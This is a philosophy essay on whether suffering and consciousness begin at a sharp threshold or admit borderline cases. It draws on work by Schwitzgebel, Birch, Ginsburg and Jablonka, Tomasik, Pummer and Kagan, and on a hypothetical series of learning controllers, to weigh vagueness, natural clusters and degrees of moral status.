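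Schwitzgebel doubts that knowing what something is would reveal all the ways of making its name precise. Someone may know that gold is the element with 79 protons and still not know whether a nucleus halfway through splitting counts as gold. Perkins agrees with Goff that certain versions of dualism rule out borderline consciousness, but thinks that physicalism allows it. Anyone who finds borderline cases plausible can therefore treat Goff's argument as a reason to give up dualism rather than to attribute consciousness to tables.

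Michael Tye tries to keep both intuitions. According to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye previously argued that consciousness is vague. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye divides consciousness into two elements. The first, which he writes as "consciousness*", is an intrinsic property of all matter and has no borderline cases. The second is an arrangement of matter in which representations are available to guide thought and action. An animal is conscious when its matter has this arrangement, and whether it does can be vague.

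This theory would not give the defender of a threshold a sharp line. Consciousness* is sharp, but all the matter in both c0 and c1000 has it, so it cannot distinguish the thermostat from the machine with the injured dog's functions. Only the arrangement of the matter distinguishes them, and Tye agrees that the arrangement is vague. Schwitzgebel adds that the theory assumes a new basic property of matter without explicitly answering Antony or Simon. Goff's conclusion does not provide a line for suffering either, because even if every table were conscious, we would still have to ask which conscious things suffer.

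### All-or-none perception in the laboratory

Experiments on human vision provide some support for a sudden switch. People who notice one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target that appears within about half a second, an effect called the attentional blink. In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene asked volunteers to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, on a 21-point scale. On each trial, volunteers either saw the word about as well as they saw words outside the blink or did not detect it at all. In 2005 Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene reported that brain responses to seen and unseen words began alike and separated after about 270 milliseconds.

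Other results are less clear-cut. In visual masking, most people see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds and miss one shown for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. Sy and colleagues (2021) concluded that conscious perception can be both graded and discrete. Schwitzgebel cites their paper and the one by Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene for the claim that people's responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns.

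Neither kind of result shows directly whether borderline consciousness exists. A volunteer who chooses the middle of the scale may be having a definite experience of a faint word. And a volunteer who gives an all-or-none rating afterwards may still have had a short period in which it was vague whether they were seeing the word.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about where suffering begins among different systems. They vary what one person sees while her brain keeps the same structure, and she is conscious throughout, including when she misses the word. The plain thermostat also switches abruptly, yet it stands at one end of a smooth series. Human brains could likewise switch abruptly between seeing and missing a word, even if the switch became steadily more gradual in simpler brains. Graded perception in humans would not rule out a sharp line between species either, because an ability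 that varies smoothly in everyone who has it might be entirely missing from other animals. To find out whether there is such a line, researchers would have to compare systems with different structures, most of which cannot rate what they perceive.

### If phenomenal properties are an illusion

Schwitzgebel raises the choice between a sharp and a vague line even for illusionists, who deny that anything has phenomenal properties. He defines "quasi-consciousness" as the scientifically acceptable psychological property that is present in everything philosophers regard as a clear case of consciousness, such as feeling a pinch, and absent from clear cases of its absence, such as the processes that keep a person balanced while walking. If several properties fit, it is the most scientifically useful one. By definition, some systems are quasi-conscious and others are not, so we can ask whether the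 line between them is sharp. Illusionists can ask the same about suffering, because they agree that a person with a burnt hand suffers and a brick does not.

However, illusionism removes much of the case for a sharp line. Simon's second step requires that no functional description can settle whether something is conscious. On a functional account of suffering, such descriptions do settle whether something suffers, wherever there is a definite answer, and can show why other cases are borderline. Suppose damage to a machine interrupts about half of its other activities, leaves a record that lasts a few seconds, and only occasionally changes its later behaviour. On the functional account, these facts explain why the machine is a borderline case, much as a man's height of five foot ten explains why he is a borderline case of "tall". A critic may object that the description leaves out whether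 the machine feels anything, but if "feels" refers to phenomenal properties, illusionists deny that anything has them.

Illusionists hold that suffering consists of functions, so on their view it could begin at a sharp line only if some function changed abruptly. They should look for such a change in the system's behaviour and internal workings.

Borderline consciousness also raises a problem mainly for people who believe in phenomenal properties. Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same jobs. He finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade or suddenly vanish, and infers that the final system would be conscious. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, resists this conclusion partly by appealing to vagueness at the boundaries of consciousness. So a believer in phenomenal properties who relies on Chalmers's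 argument to show that machines can suffer has reason to worry about borderline cases. An illusionist with a functional account doesn't need the argument, because on that account nothing relevant changes when each chip does exactly what the neuron did.

Illusionists can also offer an explanation of why experience seems to be either on or off. On Frankish's account, the brain's model of its own reactions presents them as a single quality without parts. Such a quality can't be partly present, so if we trust the model, it must be either completely present or completely absent. But a creature could have any number of the reactions that the model summarizes.

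Simplicity alone does not explain the intuition that experience begins at a sharp line. Redness also seems to be a simple quality, yet people readily accept shades between red and orange. They can also accept that an experience might be on the border between a pain and a tickle. But the line between having some experience and having none seems sharp to them. The illusionist could add that the brain's model has no way to represent a reaction as half present, so introspection presents either a quality or nothing. But someone who believes in phenomenal properties can explain the intuition just as well by saying that introspection detects only definite experiences. Schwitzgebel's comparison with the filter is an explanation of this kind, and it does not require any illusion.

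The history of ideas about life is another reason for doubt. Many people once thought that everything was either alive or lifeless, and they did not get that idea from a simplified model of their own reactions. They may have assumed that living things shared a hidden essence, as people often do with natural kinds that no one yet understands. The belief that experience is either on or off could have a similar source.

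So the intuition of sharpness is not good evidence for illusionism, but the explanation can still weaken the case for a sharp line. If experience would seem to be on or off whether or not it really was, then the way it seems is not evidence that it really is on or off. This doesn't show that there are borderline cases. Evidence for them has to come from the gradual nature of whatever suffering consists of.

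The illusion must also have begun somewhere, but it need not have begun at a sharp line. For an illusionist, experience seems simple to a creature if the creature represents or judges it to be simple, and there can be borderline cases of judging. Suffering also need not have begun when the illusion did. An animal might have some of the reactions that make pain bad on Frankish's account without having a model of them detailed enough to mislead it.

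A functional jump could help someone who defends a threshold even if it weren't perfectly sharp. Suppose a damage signal affects only one component in controllers up to c430, but takes over attention, memory and planning together from c440 onwards. If suffering depended on that takeover, only the nine controllers in between would be borderline cases, instead of about four hundred.

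## Can a vague boundary be a real one?

If a damage signal took over a controller's attention, memory and planning somewhere between c430 and c440, there would be no exact first sufferer, but a line drawn there would reflect a change in the machines. Puberty also has no exact first day, yet over a few years children grow quickly, change shape and become fertile, and the same group of hormones drives all these changes. The age of majority is exact to the day only because legislators chose a number. When England lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970, every 19-year-old legally became an adult overnight without becoming more mature.

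A boundary doesn't have to be sharp to mark a real difference, and a sharp boundary may exist only because people agreed on it. Viruses make the line between living and non-living things vague, and mules are neither horses nor donkeys, but neither distinction is a matter of convention. If the threshold for suffering is like these, its defender can admit that it is vague without conceding that it is arbitrary.

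### Clusters and what holds them together

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of what makes such categories real. On his view, many of the kinds that scientists study are clusters of properties that members tend to share because some mechanism makes the properties occur together. No single property has to be present in every member. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs, sharp teeth and a taste for deer, but a tiger that has lost a leg and most of its teeth is still a tiger. The properties go together because tigers interbreed and inherit their genes from a common stock, so their bodies develop in much the same way.

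Such kinds will have borderline cases, because these mechanisms work imperfectly and evolution changes them slowly. They are still useful for prediction. A zoologist who learns that an unseen animal is a tiger can predict a good deal about its diet, claws and cubs. The category of objects weighing more than three kilograms has an exact boundary, but she could predict almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it belongs there.

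Boyd's account suggests a test for a proposed threshold. Many properties relevant to suffering must change together near the line, and one mechanism must explain why. That mechanism can't be somebody's decision to draw the line there, because otherwise the age of majority would pass. At 18, people in England gain the right to make a will, own land and go to court in their own name. A single thing, the law, explains why they gain these rights together, but Parliament could have chosen a different age.

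Suppose ten properties bear on whether a controller suffers, such as getting distracted by damage, remembering it for a long time and giving up other goals for relief. If they first appear at even intervals, at c100, c200 and so on up to c1000, a line at c500 is no better than one at c300. But if eight of them first appear between c480 and c520, because all eight depend on the same system for sharing information, a line at c500 is much better than one at c300, though hardly better than one at c505.

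### A cluster of learning abilities

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a cluster of this kind for consciousness. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) models the proposal on research into the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for it, including metabolism, growth, reproduction and the storage of information. The chemist Tibor Gánti and others suggested unlimited heredity, the ability to found lineages that can vary in open-ended ways, as a single marker that requires all these capacities. Viruses also have this ability, but only because living hosts copy them.

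Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning. Associative learning is learning that one thing goes with another, as when a dog learns that a bell means food. The unlimited kind has five features, which we can illustrate with an animal that a wasp has stung:

- The animal can learn to avoid a compound of features, such as black and yellow stripes together with a buzz and a smell.
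- The compound can be new to the animal, with no built-in reaction attached to it.
- Once the animal fears wasps, it can learn to fear a bush where wasps gather, even if none has stung it there. This is called second-order conditioning, and it allows long chains of associations.
- The animal can connect the wasp with a sting that comes after the wasp has gone out of sight. This is called trace conditioning.
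- If wasps turn out to be harmless, the animal quickly stops avoiding them.

"Unlimited" means that no animal could live long enough to learn all the associations open to it. An animal that can distinguish ten colours, ten shapes, ten sounds and ten smells can meet 10,000 combinations of one of each, which form 100 million ordered pairs. At one pair a second, learning every pair would take more than three years, and at the same rate, learning every chain of three combinations would take more than 30,000 years.

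Birch and colleagues call the five features a natural cluster. The features don't logically imply one another, but animals in realistic surroundings need them together. An animal that glimpses some stripes between the leaves has to complete the pattern, which is a kind of association. If it already fears the complete pattern, learning to fear the glimpse amounts to second-order conditioning. To tell two patterns apart, the animal has to remember one while it examines the other, and the same kind of memory can help it connect a pattern with a sting that comes later. Because a predator can suddenly appear at a good feeding place, these abilities would be of little use to an animal that could not revise what it had learned.

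Learning of this kind also seems to require eight capacities that Birch and colleagues regard as hallmarks of consciousness. These include broadcasting information across the brain, combining features into objects, selective attention, evaluating things as good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. Birch and colleagues think most researchers would accept that the eight together are enough for consciousness in a living organism, but they do not claim that any one is necessary. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) includes pain among the experiences whose evolutionary origin the marker is supposed to help date, so the marker is relevant to suffering.

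Schwitzgebel objects that capacities like these come in degrees, and the arithmetic above supports him. An animal that could distinguish only two colours, two shapes, two sounds and two smells would have 16 combinations to learn about. Evolution could add further distinctions one at a time, and learning would not suddenly become open-ended at any point.

The objection shows that the boundary is vague, but a cluster can have a vague boundary. The changes of puberty, for example, also come in degrees. It would be a much bigger problem if animals often had some of the five features without the others, so that some could connect events across long gaps but never learn about compounds, while others could do the reverse.

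Nobody knows how often that happens. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. Birch and colleagues know of no experiment that tested these features together. In honeybees and fruit flies, the evidence on compounds comes mostly from vision and the evidence on second-order conditioning from smell, and the two could depend on different mechanisms. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all the features, and that sea slugs and nematode worms do not. If they are right, the properties change together.

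Even a confirmed cluster would not be enough to support a threshold view, which also requires grounds for excluding things at the bottom of the series, such as thermostats. Unlimited associative learning is only a positive marker, so finding it in an animal is evidence that the transition to consciousness is complete, but failing to find it is not evidence that the animal is unconscious. At best, it marks the upper edge of the grey area.

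The reasons for expecting a cluster apply to animals that have to survive in the wild. An engineer, however, could write a program that performs trace conditioning and nothing else, and keep it running even if it were useless. Birch and colleagues accept that people might even build a machine with unlimited associative learning and few of the hallmarks, but argue that it would not count against a marker for evolution, because it would owe its abilities to living designers, much as a virus depends on its host. This is a fair defence of the marker, but it means that a boundary that is real among animals may not exist among machines, where the trivialization problem mostly arises.

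If the conjecture about which animals have the package is right, the package evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and the ancestors of octopuses and squid. That would be good evidence that the features belong together for a reason. But these animals' brains are built very differently. The mechanism behind the cluster might be the same in all three groups if we describe it by what it does, but we would find three mechanisms if we described it in terms of nerve cells. Boyd's account therefore leaves open whether these animals are one kind of learner or three.

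### Which property does the word pick out?

The vagueness of "bald" concerns a scale everyone has in mind, roughly how much hair a person has. Other words are unsettled in a different way. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) discusses an example that the philosopher David Papineau took from Ned Block. Suppose an Inuit community has a traditional word for whale oil, and someone introduces a petroleum product that looks the same and serves the same purposes. The word applies to the new product if it means anything with that appearance and use, but not if it means a substance that comes from whales.

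The petroleum is not a borderline case on either reading, since it clearly doesn't come from whales and clearly has the right appearance and use. But the two properties had always occurred together, so people's use of the word had never settled which one it stood for, and further chemical analysis would not settle it. Papineau thinks that the concept of consciousness is unsettled in the same way, and that not even God could tell whether a silicon duplicate of a person was in pain.

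Birch (2022) works out what this would mean for animals. He considers materialists who think that consciousness is a physical property but that nobody could discover this by analysing the concept. On their view, people form the concept by attending to their own experiences and thinking "that sort of thing". Whenever they do this, at least two properties are present. One is functional, such as the broadcasting of information across the brain, and the other is the particular arrangement of neurons that does the broadcasting in humans. Other mammals may share this arrangement, but it probably depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have.

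In a 2021 study by Robyn Crook, pygmy octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot and stopped when they received a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic. Suppose these octopuses have the functional property, though they lack the mammalian arrangement of neurons. If nothing settles which of these two properties "conscious" refers to, there is no fact about whether the octopuses are conscious, however much anyone learns about their brains.

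Birch calls vagueness along a single scale "mild" indeterminacy. He expects it to affect few animals, since there may be no living species in the borderline region. If most animals turned out to be borderline cases of a supposed natural kind, he thinks we should suspect that it wasn't a natural kind and look for a better one. Machines could still fill the borderline region, because an engineer could deliberately build every controller from c300 to c700. Birch calls indeterminacy "radical" when it concerns which property the word refers to. Radical indeterminacy would affect birds, reptiles, fish, octopuses, insects and any future robots, and Birch finds every rule he considers for acting under it troubling.

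Radical indeterminacy is also much worse for a threshold view. Under mild indeterminacy, the defender can say that suffering requires enough of a certain mechanism, admit that "enough" is vague, and still have clear cases at both ends. Under radical indeterminacy, there may be no single property that a system must have enough of. Controllers above some vague point such as c500 suffer if suffering requires the functional property, but no controller does if it requires mammalian neurons. So even c1000, whose states do everything an injured dog's states do, would not be a clear case either way, and placing the line more carefully on either scale would not change that.

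Chin doubts that Papineau has shown the concept of consciousness to be unsettled, because two properties can go together without making a word ambiguous between them. Tall people almost always have long thigh bones, for example, but "tall" is not ambiguous between height and thigh-bone length. This is a good reply to anyone who infers ambiguity from correlation alone. However, speakers know independently of the correlation that "tall" is about height. The materialists Birch discusses think much of what people believe about consciousness is false, including that it is not physical, so they have fewer beliefs they can use to determine what the concept refers to.

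Nicholas Shea suggests another way of choosing between the candidates, which is to pick the one that explains why predictions made with the concept succeed. Birch illustrates this with Peter Carruthers's comparison of the concept of consciousness to a person's habit of calling certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose these places all have little poverty and few guns, and the person correctly predicts that litter there will soon disappear. If the lack of poverty explains why such predictions succeed and the lack of guns does not, Shea would say that the person is talking about poverty. Birch accepts this for neighbourhoods but thinks the method fails to separate a function from the neurons that carry it out. For example, people tend to remember what they perceive consciously, and broadcasting and memory explain this as well as the neurons responsible for them do. Animals without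 those neurons could help separate the two explanations, but only if we already knew which of these animals were conscious.

People who hold a functional account of suffering avoid much of this difficulty. They think suffering depends on what a state does, so an octopus's lack of a neocortex doesn't count against its being able to suffer. But they still have to choose between functional roles. Carruthers worries mainly about a choice of this kind, between a global workspace of some sort and one with the specific layout of the human workspace. Suppose that controllers from about c50 register damage and learn to avoid it. From about c440, damage also takes over attention, memory and planning. From about c900, the controller has a simplified model of its own reactions that presents them as a single awful quality. Severe pain in people involves all three roles, so people have rarely had to distinguish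 them in ordinary talk about suffering. Each role might even mark the start of a genuine cluster, in which case defenders of the threshold view would have three natural boundaries to choose from.

Shea's suggestion is more useful here, as Birch agrees it is for Carruthers's version of the problem, because different roles explain different things. When people know that someone is suffering, they correctly infer that she will find it hard to concentrate, give up a good deal for relief and dread a repetition. The role that begins at c50 explains why a creature avoids what hurt it, but not why it can't concentrate. The role that begins at c440 explains all three inferences. The self-model that begins at c900 seems mainly to add an explanation of how people describe their pain. This is a reason to think "suffering" refers to something like the role that begins at c440, although someone who thought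 it most important to explain those descriptions could reasonably disagree.

Chin proposes that scientists may choose a definition, as long as they choose among kinds that research has discovered. Biologists already do this with "species". Those who study mammals can group animals by whether they interbreed, but this doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, so different groups of biologists use definitions that suit their work. Chalmers objects that a definition can't create or remove a mouse's experience. An illusionist can answer that the definition changes nothing in the mouse. But if a choice of definition decides whether the mouse suffers, the definition alone can't be the reason for treating the mouse one way rather than another.

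### Is suffering like a table?

Tomasik thinks the concept of consciousness, like the concept of "tableness", is "up to us to define". A definition could sort every object into tables and non-tables, but it would be artificial because no single trait makes an object a table. Similarly, he thinks there is probably no single step in building a mind that adds everything of moral importance. He also compares recognizing minds to seeing faces in clouds and toast. Something in the brain may react to signs such as learning, speech and flexible behaviour, and react more weakly when only some of them are present.

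The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* says that the word "consciousness" can point to many distinctions at once, and suggests that more precise words might replace it. It does not conclude that consciousness is unreal.

The comparison with tables combines the claim that suffering involves many traits, none of them decisive, with the claim that the concept is up to us. The first claim is plausible, but it does not establish the second. Being a tiger also involves many traits, none of them decisive, yet people did not decide what tigers have in common. Tables have flat tops at a convenient height because people make them to sit at, and when walkers eat lunch on a flat boulder, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is really a table. Whether the concept of suffering is up to us in this way depends on whether anything besides our interests makes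 its features occur together. Tomasik's evidence that brains vary gradually does not settle this, because the features could still appear together within a small part of that gradual variation.

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that there is no property of consciousness to discover. The main steps are these:

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" something, are imprecise.
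2. Questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?" assume that there is a precise answer.
3. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could work out which things have it, and to what extent.
4. Nobody could do this with an imprecise definition, however much they knew.
5. So consciousness, as people usually think of it, does not exist.

Anthis grants that people can point to their own experience, but he thinks pointing to an example does not define a property that other things could share. Suppose someone draws several shapes, points to one and calls it a "baltad", a word she has just made up with no definition in mind. Nobody could work out which of the other shapes were baltads, even after seeing more examples. On this view, saying that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious is incoherent until someone defines "conscious" more exactly.

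The argument depends mostly on the third step. By that standard, neither life nor mountains exist, because nobody could discover whether a virus is alive or whether a 282-metre hill is a mountain. Anthis accepts this. He doesn't object to talking about wetness, brightness or even consciousness as loose clusters, provided that people don't expect every case to have an answer. This conclusion is much milder than the fifth step suggests, and a defender of a vague threshold can agree with it.

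The remaining disagreement is about how much freedom people have in drawing the boundary. Anthis thinks scientists can investigate which mental capacities a creature has, but that deciding which capacities to call parts of consciousness is relatively arbitrary. He compares this decision to the change in how people used the word "star". They once used it for bright points in the sky, including planets, and later restricted it to balls of plasma held together by gravity. He regards this as a change in language, not a discovery about which objects were stars.

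But astronomers had a good reason to make the change. The objects they continued to call stars shine for the same reason and go through similar stages, so astronomers can predict a great deal about an object once they know it is a star. Similarly, a child who points to one tiger and asks which other animals are of that kind has asked a reasonable question, even if she has no definition in mind. A baltad has nothing further in common with other shapes for anyone to discover. Whether suffering is more like a tiger or a baltad depends partly on how brains and other systems work, so Anthis's argument about definitions can't settle it in advance.

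The history of the idea of life supports the same conclusion. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the eliminativist prediction that we will abandon the idea of phenomenal consciousness, as biologists abandoned the vital force once they understood metabolism, cells and genes. But biologists kept the distinction between living and non-living things, because the discoveries that made the force unnecessary also explained why living things have so much in common. Illusionists could likewise drop phenomenal properties and keep the concept of suffering, if the functions of suffering turned out to be connected in a similar way.

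A critic of Tomasik's view might still complain that it leaves suffering inherently fuzzy. Two people could agree on every fact about how a chicken's brain works and still disagree about whether the chicken suffers. One might say it does because it avoids injury and shows distress, and the other that it does not because it cannot reason about its own thoughts. If there is no correct definition, neither could show the other was wrong. It would also be hard to campaign against suffering if nobody could say what it was.

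Functionalists can reply that the idea of suffering as a functional state need not be vague. A sufficiently precise theory of what causes suffering and what suffering does would provide objective criteria for identifying it. Suffering itself would not have to be precise for us to have such a theory, though a critic may claim otherwise. Doctors know exactly which hormones drive puberty, although puberty has no exact beginning.

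But precision alone doesn't make a boundary non-arbitrary. A theory on which a system suffers only if it can store a thousand memories of damage would give objective answers about every machine and animal, but the threshold would still be arbitrary. Research on whether the features of suffering share a mechanism would help more. Suppose that distress, loss of concentration, lasting fear and a willingness to give things up for relief depend on one mechanism in people, dogs and chickens, and that reasoning about one's own thoughts depends on another. The person who denied that the chicken suffers would then have to explain why she had singled out such reasoning when so little else depended on it. If the features turned out to have no common mechanism, and each appeared without the others in some species, she could say that the two of them agreed about the chicken and differed only over the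 meaning of "suffering".

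## Do degrees of suffering or moral status remove the need for a threshold?

The two people who disagree about the chicken both assume that it either suffers or doesn't. They could instead agree that it suffers to some extent and argue about how much. A thermostat might then count for almost nothing, a chicken for something and a person for a great deal, and nobody would have to set a threshold. This is a natural reply to the objection that every cutoff is arbitrary, but "it suffers only a little" is ambiguous.

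### Four quantities

Someone who says that a robot suffers only a little could mean any of these:

- Its pain is mild, like a person's pain from a scratchy label.
- It is barely a sufferer, because it has very little of whatever makes a system capable of suffering.
- It suffers, but its pain matters less than an equally intense pain in a person.
- It probably doesn't suffer at all.

The learning thermostat shows how much these degrees can differ. Suppose we measure the intensity of a bad state by the share of a system's activity that it takes over. A thermostat in a cold room would then be in agony, because responding to the cold takes up all its activity. Anyone who uses this measure and still thinks the thermostat hardly matters has to say that it is barely a sufferer, that its suffering has little weight, or that it probably doesn't suffer.

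Philosophers have not settled how the intensity of suffering relates to degrees of being a sufferer. *Mind and Value*, the Global Priorities Institute's list of open research questions, includes whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are, if consciousness has degrees, and therefore in how bad they are. Another question on the list is whether a honeybee's feelings, if it has any, cover only a fraction of the human range of intensity.

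How much a being's interests count is a moral question. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, follows the philosopher Allen Buchanan in distinguishing moral standing, which a being either has or lacks, from moral status, which can be higher or lower. A being has moral standing if its interests count at all for its own sake. Two beings with moral standing might still differ in status, so that the same pain counts for more in one than in the other.

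Probability is easy to mistake for the other three because it can lead to the same number. Ladak explains that Jeff Sebo has proposed that we could multiply the value of a being's interests by our confidence that it is sentient. Someone who is 1% confident that a robot suffers as a dog does would give its pain a hundredth of the weight of the dog's. Someone who is certain that the robot is 1% of a sufferer might do the same. But a better theory of pain could change the first person's confidence to 0% or 100%, while the second person already claims to know everything relevant about the robot.

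Tomasik thinks sentience comes in degrees, but he adds that people who consider it all-or-nothing should still give some probability to reinforcement learners having experiences that matter. On an all-or-nothing view, this is the probability that the learner is above a threshold, so it does not replace the threshold.

### A small step with a large moral effect

Degrees of suffering or moral status are attractive partly because an all-or-nothing threshold can make a tiny difference in mechanism matter far too much. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* uses "hypersensitivity" to describe cases where a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another. For example, it would be very strange if someone deserved hell instead of heaven because he uttered one more mild obscenity.

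Suppose that c437 is the first controller that suffers and that its suffering counts in full. A year in a bad state is then a serious misfortune for c437 and no misfortune for c436. A thousand years would be terrible for c437 and would still not matter for c436. One step along the series therefore makes at least as much moral difference as any number of years of suffering. Pummer's more exact definition of hypersensitivity, which avoids the words "slight" and "radical", has this form. Hypersensitivity occurs when one difference counts for at least as much as any number of other differences, none of them smaller than it. To apply this definition to the controllers, we have to be willing to compare a step in the series with a year of suffering.

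Many cutoffs are not hypersensitive. For example, the last straw breaks the camel's back by setting off other changes, which together make the difference. It would be much more puzzling if removing a loose brick from the top of a building made it stop being a building. The step from c436 to c437 would be puzzling in the same way, unless the extra bit of mechanism triggered a larger change in how the machine worked.

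A cutoff can also be harmless because crossing it changes very little. Being a heap may consist only in having enough grains of sand, arranged in the right way. If so, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same borderline pile, and a pile that barely qualifies differs by just one grain from one that falls short. Pummer is sympathetic to this treatment of heaps, which comes from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagined a scientist who could flip any number of switches, each making the person who left the operating room slightly less like the one who entered. He thought we could choose to say that the original person survives up to a certain number of switches, but added that "since our choice was arbitrary, it cannot justify any claim about what matters".

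This creates a difficulty for defenders of an all-or-nothing threshold who hold a functional account of suffering. On their account, to suffer is just to have enough of the relevant mechanism. They can say it isn't mysterious that c437 suffers and c436 doesn't, since the two differ only slightly in that mechanism. But such a slight difference seems too small to make a bad year a serious misfortune for one machine and no misfortune at all for the other.

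Making the line vague does not remove this difficulty. Pummer imagines a hundred worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, yet ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. If it were indeterminate which world was the exception, we would avoid an arbitrary choice among them, but it would still be incredible that there was an exception. Similarly, on each of the 401 sharpenings of "suffers", one step takes a system from not mattering at all to mattering in full.

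Pummer's own argument is mainly about spectrum arguments, which are meant to show, for example, that a vast number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than ten billion excellent ones. They proceed by small steps, each slightly lowering the quality of life and greatly increasing the number of people. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, disagrees with Pummer and thinks at least some of these arguments arise from vagueness. If the same were true of the series of controllers, it would help explain why the small-step premise misleads people, but it would not make it more plausible that two almost identical machines differ completely in moral importance.

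### Equality above the line

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a threshold of this general kind for persons. He held that people are owed equal justice because they are moral persons, who can form a conception of what is good for them and have a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different extents, but Rawls treated being a moral person as a range property, which everyone above a minimum has equally. Being inside a circle is also a range property, since a point near the edge is just as much inside the circle as the centre is.

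On a similar view of suffering, any system with enough of the mechanism to pass a threshold counts fully as a sufferer. This avoids ranking people by how well their brains work. But Floris (2023) notes in *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* that someone may still ask why differences above the threshold are irrelevant.

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, thinks Rawls gives no plausible answer, and notes that Rawls does not say exactly where the threshold lies. He has the same worry about Kantian views, on which the capacity for rational agency gives all persons equal status. He compares them to a view on which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, it is unclear why someone seven feet tall should not outrank someone who has only just passed six feet.

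One objection to a range property is that it makes a tiny difference near the line very important. Arneson answers this by making the line thick. Beings below its lower edge are definitely not persons, beings above its upper edge definitely are, and those in between have an indeterminate status. The edges can be far enough apart that the difference between them clearly matters. He still objects that the thick line's position seems arbitrary, and that Rawls merely stipulates that differences above it do not affect moral status.

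One could look instead for a capacity that has no degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are beings who want certain desires to move them to act. Arneson replies by imagining a deer that, when in heat, feels a brief wave of revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze. The feeling involves no reflection and leads to nothing, so it would be odd if it made the deer a person. He also imagines a creature that makes three decisions in its life, one per decade, each to have lunch now. It can set itself a goal, but people value the ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace, and that ability comes in degrees. These creatures are trivial instances of personhood, much as the robot with three sensors was a trivial instance of a conscious mind.

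Arneson's complaint about differences above the line is easier to answer for suffering than for personhood. According to Peter Singer, similar interests count equally whoever has them, so a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally intense toothache in a human. A more elaborate brain may allow a being to suffer in more ways or more intensely, but on Singer's view it does not make a pain of a given intensity count for more. Arneson thinks Singer's utilitarianism has a real advantage because it does not have to rank beings. But Singer also holds that only beings with conscious experiences have interests, so his view still needs a line between those that can suffer and those that cannot.

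Equal moral status need not produce a jump at that line. If the first systems to suffer did so only very faintly, and later ones more and more intensely, the first systems' suffering would matter very little even if they had the same moral status as everyone else. But nobody knows that simple sufferers would suffer only faintly, and some measures of intensity imply the opposite, as the cold thermostat shows.

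### Sliding scales and hierarchies

Tomasik says that for people who value only sentience, a being's degree of sentience is the same as its degree of moral importance. He compares sentience to a symphony, in which some players are more important than others but the music can continue without any one of them. He would probably judge a minnow more sentient than an old redwood tree, and therefore more important in its own right. He doesn't think reinforcement learners are an urgent moral problem today compared with animals, but he expects them to become more important as their use spreads.

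According to Tomasik, the philosopher David DeGrazia discusses, without committing to it, a "sliding-scale model" on which moral status rises with a being's cognitive, emotional and social complexity. This scale differs from a scale of suffering, because a being could rank low on it and still be in severe pain. The model also seems to imply that a solitary octopus's pain could matter less than an equally intense pain in a sociable animal of similar intelligence. DeGrazia adds that even if only sentience matters, it is reasonable to think that sentience comes in degrees.

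The most developed hierarchy of moral status is Shelly Kagan's. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Kagan (2016) contrasts his approach with unitarianism, the common view that "pain is pain" and that similar harms to people and animals count equally. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) describe the dispute as being about whether the moral badness of pain depends on who feels it. Kagan thinks it does. On his view, a being's status depends on how developed its psychological capacities are, so a person's pain counts for more than an exactly similar pain in a pig (Ouyang 2024, *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*). Capacities that a baby will develop later, or that an injured adult would have had without the injury, can also raise a being's status.

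Kagan's main argument is about distribution. Suppose we ought to reduce inequalities in well-being, and that animals have the same moral status as people. Most animals have much less well-being than most people, so we would have to devote most of our resources to animals. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that animals have a lower status. He makes similar arguments from other principles, such as giving priority to the worst off.

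Ouyang replies that an ancient Chinese emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his possessions to his subjects. Powerful people tend to think arrangements that favour them are right, and human beings have more power over animals than any emperor had over people. Animals also can't organize protests or hold anyone to account. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition about pigs, and we also have a great deal of evidence that pigs suffer. But suspecting that we are biased gives us no positive reason to think that thermostats suffer.

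If thermostats suffer, however, Kagan's argument about distribution becomes much more pressing, because a thermostat presumably has even less well-being than a mouse. People who accept that such simple systems can suffer therefore have a strong motive to accept a hierarchy of moral status too, to avoid giving thermostats top priority.

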